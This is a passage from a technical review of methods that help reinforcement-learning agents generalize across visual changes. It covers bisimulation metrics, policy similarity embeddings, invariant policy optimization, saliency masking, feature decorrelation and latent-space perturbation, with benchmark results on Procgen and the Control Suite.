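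They tested DBC on nine Control Suite tasks, with ten runs each. With plain backgrounds, a method that learns to reconstruct the image generally scored highest. With drifting coloured circles in the background, DBC maintained its scores while those of other methods began to fall, and with natural videos DBC scored much higher than the others. An encoder trained only with circles also worked with videos. In a driving simulator with realistic scenery, DBC drove 179 metres on average, compared with 123 for SAC and 107 for DeepMDP, a method that learns to predict rewards and its own next features. However, DeepMDP's crashes were milder, and each method had only three runs.

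### The two Ninja openings under bisimulation

The backgrounds in those control tasks are independent of what the agent has to do, and the images show nearly everything that matters for reward. Neither is true of Ninja, because each training level keeps its own background and most of the level is out of view at the start.

By the inequality above, the metric has to keep the black and blue opening frames apart because their values differ, at 9.76 and 9.51. The distance is in fact much larger than the difference in value. If the agent follows a fixed route in each level, nothing is random, and the form of the distance that DBC uses reduces to a sum over time:

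d(x, y) = Σ_t γ^t · |r_t(x) − r_t(y)|.

The reward of 10 arrives after 24 steps in one level and after 50 in the other. Because the rewards come at different times, they add up instead of cancelling, and the distance between the two opening frames is 9.76 + 9.51, or about 19.3. The short level's opening frame is only 9.8 away from a state in which the character has died and will earn nothing, so by this measure it is closer to that state than to the same start in the longer level.

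In a game with one reward at the end, the distance between two frames depends only on the number of steps left in each, which is the information IDAAC is designed to remove. The short level's opening frame is therefore at distance zero from the frame of the long level with 24 steps left, even if the character should run in the first frame and jump in the second.

The two levels lead to different futures, so the metric correctly places them 19.3 apart. But the encoder receives only the opening frames, and it can reproduce that distance only by using the background. DBC would therefore train the encoder to recognise the cue.

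Zhang and colleagues' theory excludes this case by assuming that each observation identifies the underlying state. The background makes that assumption nearly true in a training set of 200 levels, because few of them look alike. The assumption is false over all possible levels, since a black background can appear on a level of any length.

Sparse rewards cause another problem, which *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (2021) addresses. A Ninja agent gets zero reward until it first reaches the goal. Until then, an encoder can reduce DBC's loss to zero by giving every image the same features, which leaves the agent unable to tell a ledge from a pit.

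### Later tests of bisimulation learning

*Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) compared DBC and four related methods with two simpler ones, plain SAC and DeepMDP. The comparison used 14 Control Suite tasks with images and 20 in which the agent receives numbers, such as joint positions, mixed with random noise. Combined with the different types of distraction, these tasks gave 370 configurations.

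DBC was consistently the worst of the seven methods. SAC and DeepMDP, which earlier studies had often overlooked, did well in both kinds of task. Two relatives of DBC did best, RAP with images and SimSR with numbers. Luo and colleagues don't identify a single reason why DBC did so much worse than in the original experiments, but they note that earlier evaluations had also reported inconsistent results for the same algorithms.

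The standard test also turned out to be easy. Most work on bisimulation learning, including the original DBC experiments, used greyscale videos as backgrounds, although some papers showed them in colour. For SAC and DeepMDP, greyscale videos were hardly more difficult than a plain background. Random noise in every pixel was the most difficult background.

A score alone doesn't show whether the encoder has learned to ignore the background, so Luo and colleagues also measured this directly. They took the average distance between the features of two observations that show the same state with different distractions (Pos), and the average distance between the features of two randomly chosen observations (Neg). Their denoising factor is

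DF = (Neg − Pos) / (Neg + Pos).

An encoder that ignores the distraction completely scores 1. If changing the distraction moves the features a third as far as switching to another observation does, the score is 0.5. Unlike the raw distances in Raileanu and Fergus's test, this score does not depend on the overall size of the features.

One experiment tested the bisimulation loss separately by training an extra encoder on that loss alone while a SAC agent collected the data. The extra encoder learned to filter out some of the noise, but less than an encoder trained only to predict its own next features. The six tasks used numerical observations, so the result may not carry over fully to images.

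Layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales the features of each observation, often mattered more than the choice of metric. It raised DeepMDP's score from 168 to 926 on a hard finger-turning task and from 348 to 776 on a walker-running task, close to SimSR's results. It also raised DBC's score on the walker task from 24 to 343.

Luo and colleagues also explain why DBC may not remove irrelevant features even in theory. The original metric, which takes a maximum over all actions, always gives two views of the same state a distance of zero. The practical versions follow the agent's own policy and guarantee this only if that policy already ignores the distraction. For example, an agent that has learned to hesitate in front of blue backgrounds collects its reward later there than in front of black ones. The blue and black views of the same state then have a positive distance, so the loss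 trains the encoder to keep the colour, which can preserve the policy's reliance on it. Other errors come from the prediction network and from stored rewards that older policies collected.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the bisimulation metric defines the reward gap imprecisely and shouldn't give rewards and next states fixed weights throughout training. Their version compares state-action pairs and adapts the weights during training. They report good results on the Control Suite and on Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks. Since the revised metric still compares rewards, it would presumably still separate the two Ninja openings.

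### Comparing actions instead of rewards

Agarwal, Machado and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, removed rewards from the comparison. Their policy similarity metric is

d*(x, y) = DIST(π*(x), π*(y)) + γ · W₁(P(·|x), P(·|y); d*),

where π* is the best policy and P is the distribution over next states when the agent follows it. For a choice between separate actions, DIST is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the policy gives every action the same probability in both states and 1 if it never chooses the same action. When nothing is random, the formula simplifies to d*(x, y) = DIST(π*(x), π*(y)) + γ · d*(x′, y′), where x′ and y′ are the next states.

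In the two Ninja openings, the best first action is to move right, so the first term is zero. If the best actions kept matching, the whole distance would be zero however different the values were, and the metric would not train the encoder to distinguish black from blue. But the metric also counts differences in later actions. If the best actions matched for ten steps and then differed until the short level ended, the distance would be about 13.8 with a discount factor of 0.999, or about 2.7 with a discount factor of 0.9. So a difference in level length need not affect policy similarity, but a difference in layout that the agent can't yet see may still separate identical frames.

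The training method softens this problem by using the metric mainly to choose matches. For each state y on a good run through one level, it finds the most similar state x̃ on a good run through another. It converts distances to similarities with Γ(x, y) = exp(−d*(x, y)/β) and then minimises

−log [Γ(x̃, y)·e^(λs(x̃, y)) / (Γ(x̃, y)·e^(λs(x̃, y)) + Σ (1 − Γ(x′, y))·e^(λs(x′, y)))].

Here s is the cosine similarity between two feature vectors, λ is a constant and the sum covers the other states x′ on the first run. The loss pulls the features of matched states together and pushes those of dissimilar states apart. It pulls the best match closer even when that match is poor, because Γ(x̃, y) in the numerator adds only a constant to the loss. So the features of the two Ninja openings would move together if the openings were each other's best match, whatever the distance between them. Agarwal and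 colleagues call the resulting features policy similarity embeddings.

The method requires the best actions in the training levels, or at least good ones. An agent that relies on a background cue may still supply them, as long as the cue works in training. Agarwal and colleagues also assume that each state has a single best policy. This would be a problem in Procgen, where some actions have identical effects but total variation would count them as different.

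### The jumping task

Agarwal and colleagues' main test is a game in which a white block moves right along a floor and must jump over a grey obstacle. The jump succeeds only at one exact distance from the obstacle. The obstacle can be in 26 positions and the floor at 11 heights, and the agents trained on 18 of the 286 resulting tasks. They learned by imitating perfect runs, each of which contains one jump. To do well on the other tasks, an agent has to ignore the floor's height and attend to the block's distance from the obstacle.

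The table shows the percentage of new tasks solved, averaged over 100 runs. The training tasks are spread out in the "wide" set, close together in the "narrow" set, and random in the third set. The random filters are those of Lee and colleagues.

| Method | Wide | Narrow | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout and weight penalty | 17.8 | 10.2 | 9.3 |
| Bisimulation transfer | 17.9 | 17.9 | 30.9 |
| Policy similarity | 33.6 | 9.3 | 37.7 |
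| Random filters | 50.7 | 33.7 | 71.3 |
| Random filters and bisimulation | 41.4 | 17.4 | 33.4 |
| Random filters and policy similarity | 87.0 | 52.4 | 83.4 |

Adding policy similarity to random filters worked much better than using the filters alone, while adding bisimulation made them less effective. "Bisimulation transfer" isn't a practical method because it computes exact distances using the rules and rewards of the test tasks. Even with that advantage, it solved fewer tasks than policy similarity in two of the three sets.

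Further tests on the wide set with random filters show that the metric and the training loss both matter. When Agarwal and colleagues trained the encoder to match policy similarity distances exactly, as DBC does with its own distances, the success rate fell from 87.0% to 17.5%. Bisimulation distances had the opposite result, with a success rate of 41.4% under exact matching and 23.1% under the contrastive loss. The contrastive loss enforces the metric more effectively, which is harmful when the metric groups the wrong states.

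The metric can be computed from an imperfect policy. Agarwal and colleagues used a policy that chose the wrong action up to 40% of the time, and success stayed close to its best level.

They also made a version in which colour matters, where the agent has to jump over red obstacles but run into green ones. Random filters hide this difference, and agents trained with them solved only 6.2% of new red tasks, compared with 19.5% for dropout and a weight penalty. Policy similarity solved 37.9% on its own and 29.8% when combined with the filters. All the methods solved nearly every green task. The metric distinguishes red from green obstacles because they require different actions, so nobody has to specify in advance whether colour matters.

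These are good results for generalization from few examples, but they aren't a test of a misleading reward cue, because Agarwal and colleagues did not pair the floor's height with success in training.

### Policy similarity with video backgrounds

The best actions in the Distracting Control Suite aren't known in advance, so Agarwal and colleagues trained agents with DrQ for 500,000 steps and used their policies to compute the metric. They then trained new agents for another 500,000 steps with two background videos and tested them on 30 unseen ones. In the fairest comparison, both methods start from the same pretrained policy, so DrQ also benefits from the extra training. The table gives average scores over five runs.

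| Task | DrQ | DrQ and policy similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Ball in cup | 748 | 805 |
| Cartpole swing-up | 689 | 753 |
| Cheetah run | 219 | 282 |
| Finger spin | 764 | 803 |
| Reacher | 943 | 962 |
| Walker walk | 709 | 829 |

Policy similarity helped in all six tasks. Its lead on the walker task was 120 points, but 240 when both methods started from random weights, so about half of the larger lead may reflect the information from the earlier training. As in the earlier experiments with these videos, the scores mostly measure how easily visual changes disrupt the agent.

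### Using differences between groups of levels

None of these methods checks whether a cue is reliable. Invariant risk minimization, which comes from supervised learning, does so by comparing several groups of training data. It looks for features for which the same predictor is optimal in every group. If a feature's relationship with the answer changes between groups, no single predictor can be optimal in all of them, so the encoder has to drop that feature.

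Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020), in *Invariant Policy Optimization*, applied the idea to reinforcement learning. If Φ is the encoder, π the policy built on its features and R^d the expected return in group d, the problem is to

maximise Σ_d R^d(π ∘ Φ), where π must also maximise R^d(π ∘ Φ) in each group d separately.

*Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies* (2023) describes a similar extension for agents that copy demonstrations, with imitation error in place of return.

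The method can work only if the misleading correlation differs between the groups. For example, an agent may reach a fork where it can't see which way the goal lies. Suppose the goal is on the left in 90% of forest levels in one group and 20% in another. No single rule about forests is best in both groups, so the features can't include the theme. If the figure is 90% in both groups, "go left in a forest" is the best rule in each, and the method keeps it.

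For a policy, a difference in the correlation between groups may not be enough. If the goal is on the left in 90% of forests in one group and 60% in the other, the best action in a forest is to go left in both groups. The expected reward for going left differs, which would affect a value function, but the constraint applies only to the policy. The best action in each true state must also be the same in both groups, or the method could discard useful features too.

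Procgen doesn't come with suitable groups. Treating each training level as its own group wouldn't help, because a policy that memorised all 200 levels would be optimal in every one. Sonar and colleagues suggest generating the groups automatically, for example by changing the colours of objects, but someone would again have to choose which feature to vary.

Solving the constrained problem exactly is difficult, so Sonar and colleagues turn it into a game. Each group has its own policy, and the agent acts on their average. They update each policy in turn to improve the average policy's return in that policy's group. Training the encoder separately made little difference, so in most experiments they passed the observations straight to the policies.

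In one test, an agent in a small grid world had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. It trained with red and green keys and was then tested with grey ones. Its average reward with grey keys was 0.85, compared with 0.80 for PPO, and its results varied much less between runs. But neither training colour signalled a higher reward or a different route, so this is evidence about fragility to visual changes rather than about misleading reward cues.

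### A test in which the nuisance predicts the right action

The linear control problem of Song and colleagues is a better test, because the nuisance part of each observation does reveal the right action during training. Sonar and colleagues used a version with 1,000 nuisance dimensions. With two training groups, the cost on new groups was 97.7 for ordinary gradient descent, 86.2 for a policy with an extra linear layer and 78.8 for the averaged policies. With ten, the costs were 68.8, 51.4 and 43.2. A controller that saw the true state had a cost of 32.1. The averaged policies therefore relied less on the nuisance part than the other two methods did, but they did not ignore it completely. With five groups and only 100 nuisance dimensions, the extra layer worked better than averaging.

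Agarwal and colleagues made the problem harder by shrinking the useful part of the observation to a tenth of its size. They trained on two groups with 500, 1,000 or 10,000 nuisance dimensions. The invariant method's cost was now 25 to 33 above that of a controller with the true state, no better than the extra layer's 25 to 26. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to a general weakness of invariant risk minimization, which cannot rule out a policy that solves every training group perfectly, even if that policy uses the nuisance dimensions.

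They then trained the first layer to give the same features to pairs of observations that were almost zero distance apart under the policy similarity metric. Each pair shows the same state with different nuisance parts. The excess cost fell to 0.03 or less. This is the strongest result for any of these methods against a deliberately misleading cue, although the policies are linear and the observations are not images.

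It is not fully clear why it worked so well. If K_d holds the first layer's weights on the nuisance part, and W_x and W_y are the matrices that generate that part in the two groups, giving matched pairs the same features requires

K_d(W_x − W_y) = 0.

Setting K_d to zero satisfies this, but so do many other weights, including some that use the nuisance part the same way in both groups. Agarwal and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent from very small starting weights brings K_d to zero, and it did in their experiments.

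## Does masking the background or perturbing internal features work better?

Some methods select the pixels the agent should use and hide or de-emphasise the rest. Others leave the image unchanged and perturb the encoder's features during training, so that the policy learns to tolerate changes in them. Both kinds raise scores on unfamiliar backgrounds, but the experiments did not include backgrounds that predicted reward, so it is much less clear whether either kind stops an agent from relying on them. Masking can also treat a background that predicts reward as important if it uses the agent's own value estimates to decide which pixels matter.

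### Masks from the agent's own value estimates

Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues, in *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning*, turned saliency maps from a diagnostic tool into a training signal. Their 2022 method, SGQN, calculates how strongly each pixel affects the Q-value, keeps a fixed share of the most influential pixels and blacks out the others. It then adds a term to the loss that penalises any difference this makes:

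L_C = (Q(s, a) − Q(s ⊙ M, a))²

Here M is the mask, which is 1 for the pixels it keeps and 0 for the rest, and ⊙ multiplies it with the image pixel by pixel. In a second task, the network receives the image blended with a random photograph and must predict the original image's mask. This trains the encoder to find the important pixels even when the picture looks different.

Bertoin and colleagues trained agents on five Control Suite tasks with a fixed background, then replaced the background with videos. In the hard version, the videos also covered the floor and the shadows. The table shows average scores for SAC with each part of the method.

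| Method | Training background | Easy videos | Hard videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 543 | 321 | 126 |
| SAC and consistency term | 781 | 647 | 362 |
| SAC and mask prediction | 940 | 789 | 375 |
| SGQN (both) | 938 | 906 | 747 |

Mask prediction alone did as well as the full method on the training background but only half as well on the hard videos, so the full method's extra robustness doesn't come from learning the task better. SVEA, the best earlier method compared, averaged 468 on the hard videos. The agents trained with a single background, so these results concern visual fragility.

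Bertoin and colleagues acknowledge that SGQN needs reasonably good initial saliency maps. If the Q-value depends on scenery, the mask may keep it, and the consistency term then doesn't penalise that dependence. Mask prediction would even train the encoder to find the misleading scenery in altered images.

Whether this happens probably depends on the size of the cue. Suppose the mask keeps 5% of a 64×64 frame, or about 205 pixels. If a backdrop of 3,000 pixels changes the value by a total of 0.25, each pixel contributes about 0.00008. In a 16-pixel coin with the same total effect, each pixel contributes about 0.016, nearly 200 times as much, so the mask would keep the coin and drop the backdrop. In the pair of Ninja levels, one with a black background and one with a blue background, blacking out the blue would make the opening frames look alike, and the consistency term would pull their values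 together. SGQN might thus weaken a cue spread over the whole backdrop but preserve a compact one, such as the timer in Sonic.

### When the floor moves with the agent

In *A Simple Framework for Generalization in Visual RL under Dynamic Scene Perturbations*, Song, Choi and colleagues used the same kind of mask only to examine agents. In a task where a simulated cheetah must run, an agent trained with SVEA responded more to the ground than to the cheetah. The ground moves through the picture as the cheetah runs, and the reward depends on running speed, so the ground's motion does indicate reward in training.

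Their 2024 method, SimGRL, has no mask. The reward alone determines which pixels the network uses, and two changes are meant to steer it away from the background. The agent receives three successive frames at a time. An ordinary encoder mixes them in its first layer, and the saliency masks for the oldest frame then often marked places where the object would only be in the later frames. SimGRL passes each frame through the first few layers separately before combining them. It also blends each training frame with a photograph that slides in a random direction:

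o_i′ = 0.5 · o_i + 0.5 · ε(x + (i − 1)d)

Here o_i is the i-th frame, ε(x) is the part of the photograph cropped at position x, and d is a random step. The photograph's motion is unrelated to the cheetah's, so background motion overall predicts reward less well. But the real floor remains visible at half strength and moves with the cheetah in every training image, so a network that can tell the floor from the photograph can still use the floor's motion to predict reward.

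*VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026) compared SimGRL with eight other methods on the Control Suite. SimGRL did best on hard video backgrounds, with a normalised score of about 0.79. On the cheetah task, however, it averaged 206 across all kinds of distraction, the lowest of the nine. That score varied little between conditions, so the main problem was probably that the agent had learned to run slowly, rather than the distractions.

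### Masks from outside the training data

A mask can also come from a source that isn't trained on the rewards. *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* lists several such methods. SAM-G picks out task-relevant objects with the Segment Anything Model, a pretrained network that divides pictures into objects. DeGuV masks the image by depth, and ViSaRL uses human judgements about which parts of an image matter. A chance link between background and reward in the training levels can't corrupt these masks. They can still have other errors, such as missing a small object, and someone has to decide which objects are relevant.

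Even a perfect background mask would leave the rest of the visual theme visible. CoinRun's 30 combinations of ground and player sprite would account by chance for about 15% of the variance in level length among 200 levels, according to the formula (k − 1)/(n − 1). This is almost as much as the backgrounds would account for. An agent that never saw the backgrounds could therefore still recognise many of its training levels by their theme.

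### Reweighting the data to break a correlation

*Learning Generalizable Agents via Saliency-Guided Features Decorrelation* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) presents SGFD, a method that reweights training samples without hiding any features. Features that occur together in the raw data become independent in the weighted data.

For example, suppose 100 samples contain 40 long desert levels, 40 short forest levels, 10 short desert levels and 10 long forest levels. Giving each sample from the two common combinations a weight of 0.625 and each sample from the two rare ones a weight of 2.5 makes all four combinations count equally, so the theme no longer predicts length.

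Reweighting becomes inefficient when exceptions are rare. If a share e of the samples breaks the pairing, n balanced samples are equivalent to only about 4e(1 − e)n equally weighted ones. With 20% exceptions, 100 samples are equivalent to 64. With 1%, they are equivalent to about four, so a few unusual levels would dominate training. Without exceptions, no weighting can separate theme from length while keeping both themes.

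SGFD has to do this without knowing which features stand for the theme. Its encoder compresses each image into 50 numbers. To measure how two of them, Z_i and Z_j, depend on each other, the method passes each through five random functions of the form √2 · cos(ωx + ψ). Ordinary covariance detects only straight-line relationships, while these functions can also pick up curved ones. The weighted cross-covariance matrix for n samples is

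C_ij(w) = (1/(n − 1)) · Σ_k (w_k · u(z_ki) − ū)ᵀ(w_k · v(z_kj) − v̄).

Here u and v are the two sets of random functions, ū and v̄ are their weighted averages, z_ki is the value of feature i in sample k, and the weights w_k add up to n. SGFD chooses the weights that minimise

Σ_{i<j} p_i · p_j · ‖C_ij(w)‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The factor p_i is large for features that help a separate classifier tell which training environment an image came from. If each environment has its own background, a pair that includes a background feature therefore counts for more than a pair of posture features. The classifier needs environment labels but no rewards, so a misleading reward can't hide the background from it. This is the reverse of SGQN's weakness, since a better cue for the environment gets more attention as something to decorrelate.

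Huang and colleagues show that the reweighting works roughly as intended. In one sample of 20 states, the simulated walker was falling in four states from one environment and two from another, because the first environment's background had disturbed the policy more. A fallen walker earns little, so the background had accidentally become a weak sign of low reward. After reweighting, each environment counted as having about three such states. In a robot-arm task, reweighting also reduced the correlation between an object's mass and the other features. Trying to decorrelate every pair of features equally, without the classifier, worked much less well.

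In the main test, agents trained on four backgrounds and were tested on a new one. SGFD averaged 786 over five Control Suite tasks, and AMBS, a bisimulation method, averaged 747. This is the fairest comparison because Huang and colleagues trained both encoders the same way. SGFD's lead was larger when the robot's body changed instead of the background, with averages of 451 and 372 on bodies outside the training range. So decorrelation seems to help more when the changed feature matters for the task. The background test can't show whether removing the correlation between background and posture caused the improvement, because the test background was unfamiliar. Swapping the training backgrounds between postures would have been more informative.

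Two aspects of the method limit what it could do in Procgen. In the published equations, the weights apply to the policy's loss but not to the loss for the Q-values, so a background that predicts return can still distort the Q-values from which the policy learns. The method also makes only visible features independent of one another. In the two Ninja openings, the background is linked to the distance to the goal, which is off the screen. The reweighting would leave this cue in place because there is no visible feature to decorrelate it from. Huang and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, noting that the method may work less well when the changing features can't be observed directly.

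### Swapping neighbouring features

Bertoin and Rachelson (2022), in *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, perturb the encoder's last convolutional layer, where each position holds a summary of one region of the image. Their method, CLOP, visits the positions in random order and, with probability α, swaps each position's summary, including all its channels, with that of a direct neighbour. The swaps are made only during training and shift objects slightly without turning them into a mixture of unrelated features.

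The table shows average scores in nine of the 16 Procgen games after PPO training on 200 levels, with and without CLOP.

| Game | PPO, training levels | CLOP, training levels | PPO, new levels | CLOP, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 18.1 | 26.9 | 4.3 | 19.2 |
| Dodgeball | 10.8 | 11.7 | 3.3 | 7.2 |
| Heist | 8.8 | 9.3 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| Climber | 10.2 | 9.6 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| CoinRun | 10.0 | 9.9 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
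| Jumper | 8.9 | 8.9 | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| CaveFlyer | 7.8 | 6.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Ninja | 9.6 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 5.8 |
| Plunder | 8.9 | 6.8 | 6.1 | 5.4 |

CLOP raised scores on new levels in 13 of the 16 games and narrowed the generalization gap in 15. In CaveFlyer, Ninja and Plunder, however, the gap narrowed only because scores fell further on the training levels than on new ones. Bertoin and Rachelson suspect that those agents needed more training.

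These tests use new levels, where layout and appearance change together, and CLOP probably helps mostly with layout. Swapping rearranges the features without changing their values, so each channel's average over the frame stays the same. Like the average pooling in Impoola, this hides the exact position of objects much better than it hides a theme that fills the screen. The improvements were also small or absent in CoinRun, Jumper and Ninja, the side-scrolling and partly visible games in which Raileanu and Fergus expect backgrounds to matter most for predicting value.

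Bertoin and Rachelson apply CLOP only to the policy's branch of the network. They reason that an overfitted value function is harmless, or even useful, because PPO uses it only on data from the training levels. But the value loss still trains the encoder that the two branches share. When they added CLOP to IDAAC, which separates the policy from the value function, the combination was no better overall than IDAAC alone.

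### Adding noise where the features vary most

Latent Space Perturbation (LSP), from November 2026, starts from a measurement of what a new background does to the features. The researchers trained an encoder in a simple platform game with a fixed appearance. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the features vary most, then the direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. If Δμ_i is the shift in the average feature along direction i when the background changes, the share of the shift in the first ten directions is

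E = Σ_{i≤10} (Δμ_i)² / Σ_i (Δμ_i)².

For new backgrounds this came to 87.5%. It was 96.1% for moving distractors and 85.2% for changes to the player's appearance.

So a new background mostly moves the features along directions in which they already varied during training. Because the appearance was fixed then, that variation came from the player's position and the layout. The policy may therefore react to a purple sky as if the character had moved. This could plausibly explain visual fragility even if the policy never learned a link between background and reward.

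LSP trains the policy to cope with such shifts. It collects features from recent play, finds the leading directions v_i and the variance λ_i along each, and gives the policy

z′ = z + Σ_i p_i · √λ_i · ε_i · v_i

in place of the features z. Each ε_i is a random number from a standard normal distribution, and p_i sets the noise as a fraction of the normal spread in that direction. The program recalculates the directions as the encoder changes. In the platform game it perturbed four directions, and in Procgen and the robot tasks only one. Noise of about 0.9 standard deviations worked best in the platform game, where LSP raised the peak return by up to 20%.

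Agents did worse with unstructured noise, which had a standard deviation of 1 in all 256 directions, than with no noise. Some of those directions hardly vary in normal play, so noise there can drown out the small signal they carry. The comparison used only one strength of unstructured noise, and weaker noise might have done less damage.

*Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* reports that PPO with LSP scored higher than plain PPO in all five Procgen games tested and had a smaller generalization gap in each. It had the highest score in BigFish and matched SGQN in Plunder, which is the closest thing here to a direct comparison of feature noise and masking. In Heist, a method that compares whole trajectories was clearly better. The researchers chose the strength and timing of the noise separately for each game, which somewhat inflates the results.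 In a simulated door-opening task, SAC with LSP reached a reward of about 20 after 520,000 steps, compared with 13 for SAC alone. In a lifting task, SAC with LSP kept improving on unfamiliar images, while plain SAC got worse after an early peak.

LSP outperformed plain SAC by a smaller margin when the researchers inverted all the colours, or changed the background, distractors and player at once. These changes push the features in directions that the noise did not cover.

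A theme that predicted reward in training would be harder for LSP to handle, because LSP picks directions by how much the features vary, without checking whether the variation matters. If two equally common themes lay one standard deviation either side of the average along the leading direction, and the noise were 0.9 standard deviations, a policy that used only that direction could still identify the theme correctly 87% of the time. Stronger noise would hide the theme better but would also obscure any useful information in the same direction. In Heist, a shift along the leading direction changed the action probabilities about four to twelve times as much as in the other four games, so the noise probably interferes with information that the agent needs in that game.

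The PPO version also has the flaw that Raileanu and colleagues found in training directly on altered images, because it compares action probabilities from noisy features with old ones from clean features.

### Keeping a world model consistent

Some agents, such as TD-MPC2, learn a model of the world and use it to plan. TD-MPC2 encodes an image, predicts how the features will change over the next few steps under various sequences of actions, and picks a promising sequence. An unfamiliar background can do extra damage to such agents because an error in the first set of features carries over into every later prediction.

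VIGOR, from October 2026, adds three things to TD-MPC2. It shifts all the training images slightly and also blends half of them with photographs. It then requires the model's predictions to match the features of the real next frame, whether or not the starting image was blended:

L_DC = ‖d(ẑ_t, a_t) − z_{t+1}‖²

Here d is the prediction network, ẑ_t the current features, and z_{t+1} the features of the next frame without a photograph. The current features come from the mixed batch at the first step and from the model's own predictions after that. Another term keeps the encoder's features similar for blended and unblended versions of the same frame.

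Park and colleagues trained agents on clean images and tested them with seven kinds of distraction: video backgrounds and changes to body colour, background colour, camera position, light position, light colour and light movement. VIGOR came first or close to first in every category except video backgrounds, where SimGRL was best at the hard level. Plain TD-MPC2 did worst on the hard videos, scoring about 0.05 on the normalised scale, compared with about 0.32 for hard changes to background colour or light colour.

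Across all the Control Suite tests, VIGOR averaged 778. The runner-up, which alters images in the frequency domain, averaged 752, and TD-MPC2 averaged 599. On four robot-arm tasks, VIGOR averaged 132 and the runner-up 92, but a few high scores account for much of that lead. Without the top and bottom quarters of the results, the averages were 59 and 51. Ablations on two of the robot-arm tasks suggest that requiring consistent predictions matters most. Removing that requirement cut the score to 46% of the full method's, while removing the encoder term cut it to 88%.

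All of this concerns unfamiliar appearance. If a theme predicted reward, the effect of Park and colleagues' consistency terms could depend on whether the photographs hid it. If they did, the encoder could reduce its loss by no longer encoding the theme. If the theme showed through, as it well might at half strength, the encoder could match the target features by recognising the theme in the blended image, and so would get better at detecting the cue.

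### Pretrained vision encoders

An encoder trained on a large collection of other images wasn't trained on the game's rewards, so it can't have learned that deserts mean long levels. It may still represent deserts very well, and the policy that uses its features can learn the association instead.

In the LSP experiments, the researchers fed images from the Distracting Control Suite to DINOv2, a pretrained vision network, without adjusting it. Its features shifted when the background changed. Mild changes moved them mostly along the leading directions, while stronger videos increasingly pushed them into new ones. The features of a small network trained on the task itself moved into new directions less. These results show that a pretrained encoder does not ignore backgrounds, but the researchers did not measure returns, so it is unclear how much an agent's performance would drop.

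The robot models of Gerigk and colleagues give the more relevant warning, since most of them relied on the background despite their pretrained vision.

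## Which methods hold up when they are compared on the same tests?

Methods that alter the training images do best when only a task's appearance changes at test time, while methods that change how an agent learns or explores do best on new Procgen levels. Some methods succeed on one test and fail badly on another. Most papers compare a new method with only a few others, often with different settings, so the best evidence comes from experiments with several methods on the same test.

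Two of these experiments tested agents designed to explore more widely rather than to ignore scenery. They appear in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues, 2023) and *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023).

| Comparison | Methods | What changes between training and test |
|---|---|---|
| Procgen, Raileanu and Fergus | PPO and eight others | Layout and visual theme together |
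| Procgen, Zisselman and colleagues | PPO and seven others | Layout and visual theme together |
| Procgen, Jiang and colleagues | PPO and three others | Layout and visual theme together |
| KAGE-Bench, Cherepanov and colleagues | PPO and five others | One visual setting, such as the background or lighting |
| Control Suite and robot arms, Park and colleagues | Nine | Background, colours, camera or lighting |

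### Average scores on Procgen

Raileanu and Fergus trained every method for 25 million steps on the same 200 levels of each of the 16 games, with ten runs per method. The table gives average scores as a percentage of PPO's, with the standard deviation between runs.

| Method | What it changes | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Nothing | 100 | 100 |
| Random filters | Colours and textures of the images | 87.6 ± 8.9 | 78.0 ± 9.0 |
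| IBAC-SNI | Limits the information in the features and adds noise | 103.4 ± 8.5 | 102.9 ± 8.6 |
| Mixreg | Blends pairs of images | 104.2 ± 3.1 | 114.6 ± 3.3 |
| Prioritized level replay | Which levels the agent practises | 106.7 ± 5.6 | 128.3 ± 5.8 |
| DrAC with a bandit | Penalises different outputs for altered images | 118.9 ± 8.0 | 139.7 ± 8.3 |
| PPG | Trains policy and value in separate phases | 144.5 ± 5.7 | 152.2 ± 5.8 |
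| DAAC | Policy encoder predicts advantages, not values | 131.0 ± 6.1 | 162.3 ± 6.2 |
| IDAAC | Also hides the order of events from the policy | 132.2 ± 5.9 | 163.7 ± 6.1 |

Random filters come last, 22 points below plain PPO on new levels. Yet Lee and colleagues found that random filters worked better than every other method they tested on unfamiliar CoinRun backgrounds. The two results are compatible, because new Procgen levels rarely show a new background. If CoinRun's 34 backgrounds are equally likely, the chance that a given one is missing from 200 training levels is (33/34)^200, or about 0.3%. Preparing an agent for unfamiliar backgrounds therefore barely helps it on new levels, but it still has to learn from distorted images. Its low training score suggests that the distortion made learning harder.

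Tuning may also have affected the results. Raileanu and Fergus ran random filters and IBAC-SNI with settings their inventors chose for CoinRun, while the other methods used settings chosen for Procgen.

The penalty that IDAAC adds to DAAC raised the score by only 1.4 points. Each method had ten runs and a standard deviation of about 6 points, so the standard error of that difference is about 2.8 points, and the penalty may have had no effect. DAAC's lead of 10.1 points over PPG is nearly four standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

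Two games contribute heavily to IDAAC's average. IDAAC scored 5.0 times as much as PPO in BigFish and 4.5 times as much in Plunder, but only about 1.4 times as much in the median game. The ratios also depend on how well PPO did. Zisselman and colleagues report a PPO score of 7.8 in Plunder, where Raileanu and Fergus report 5.2. With the higher figure, IDAAC's score in Plunder would be 3.0 times PPO's.

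*Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* reports a smaller comparison on five Procgen games. Adding noise to the encoder's features gave higher scores than RAD in four games, and matched or exceeded IBAC-SNI in four.

### Remedies on the hardest KAGE-Bench pairs

Cherepanov and colleagues tested several remedies on the eight pairs of training and test versions that were hardest for PPO. RAD with coloured boxes worked best. The table shows the average return at test, where a number closer to zero is better.

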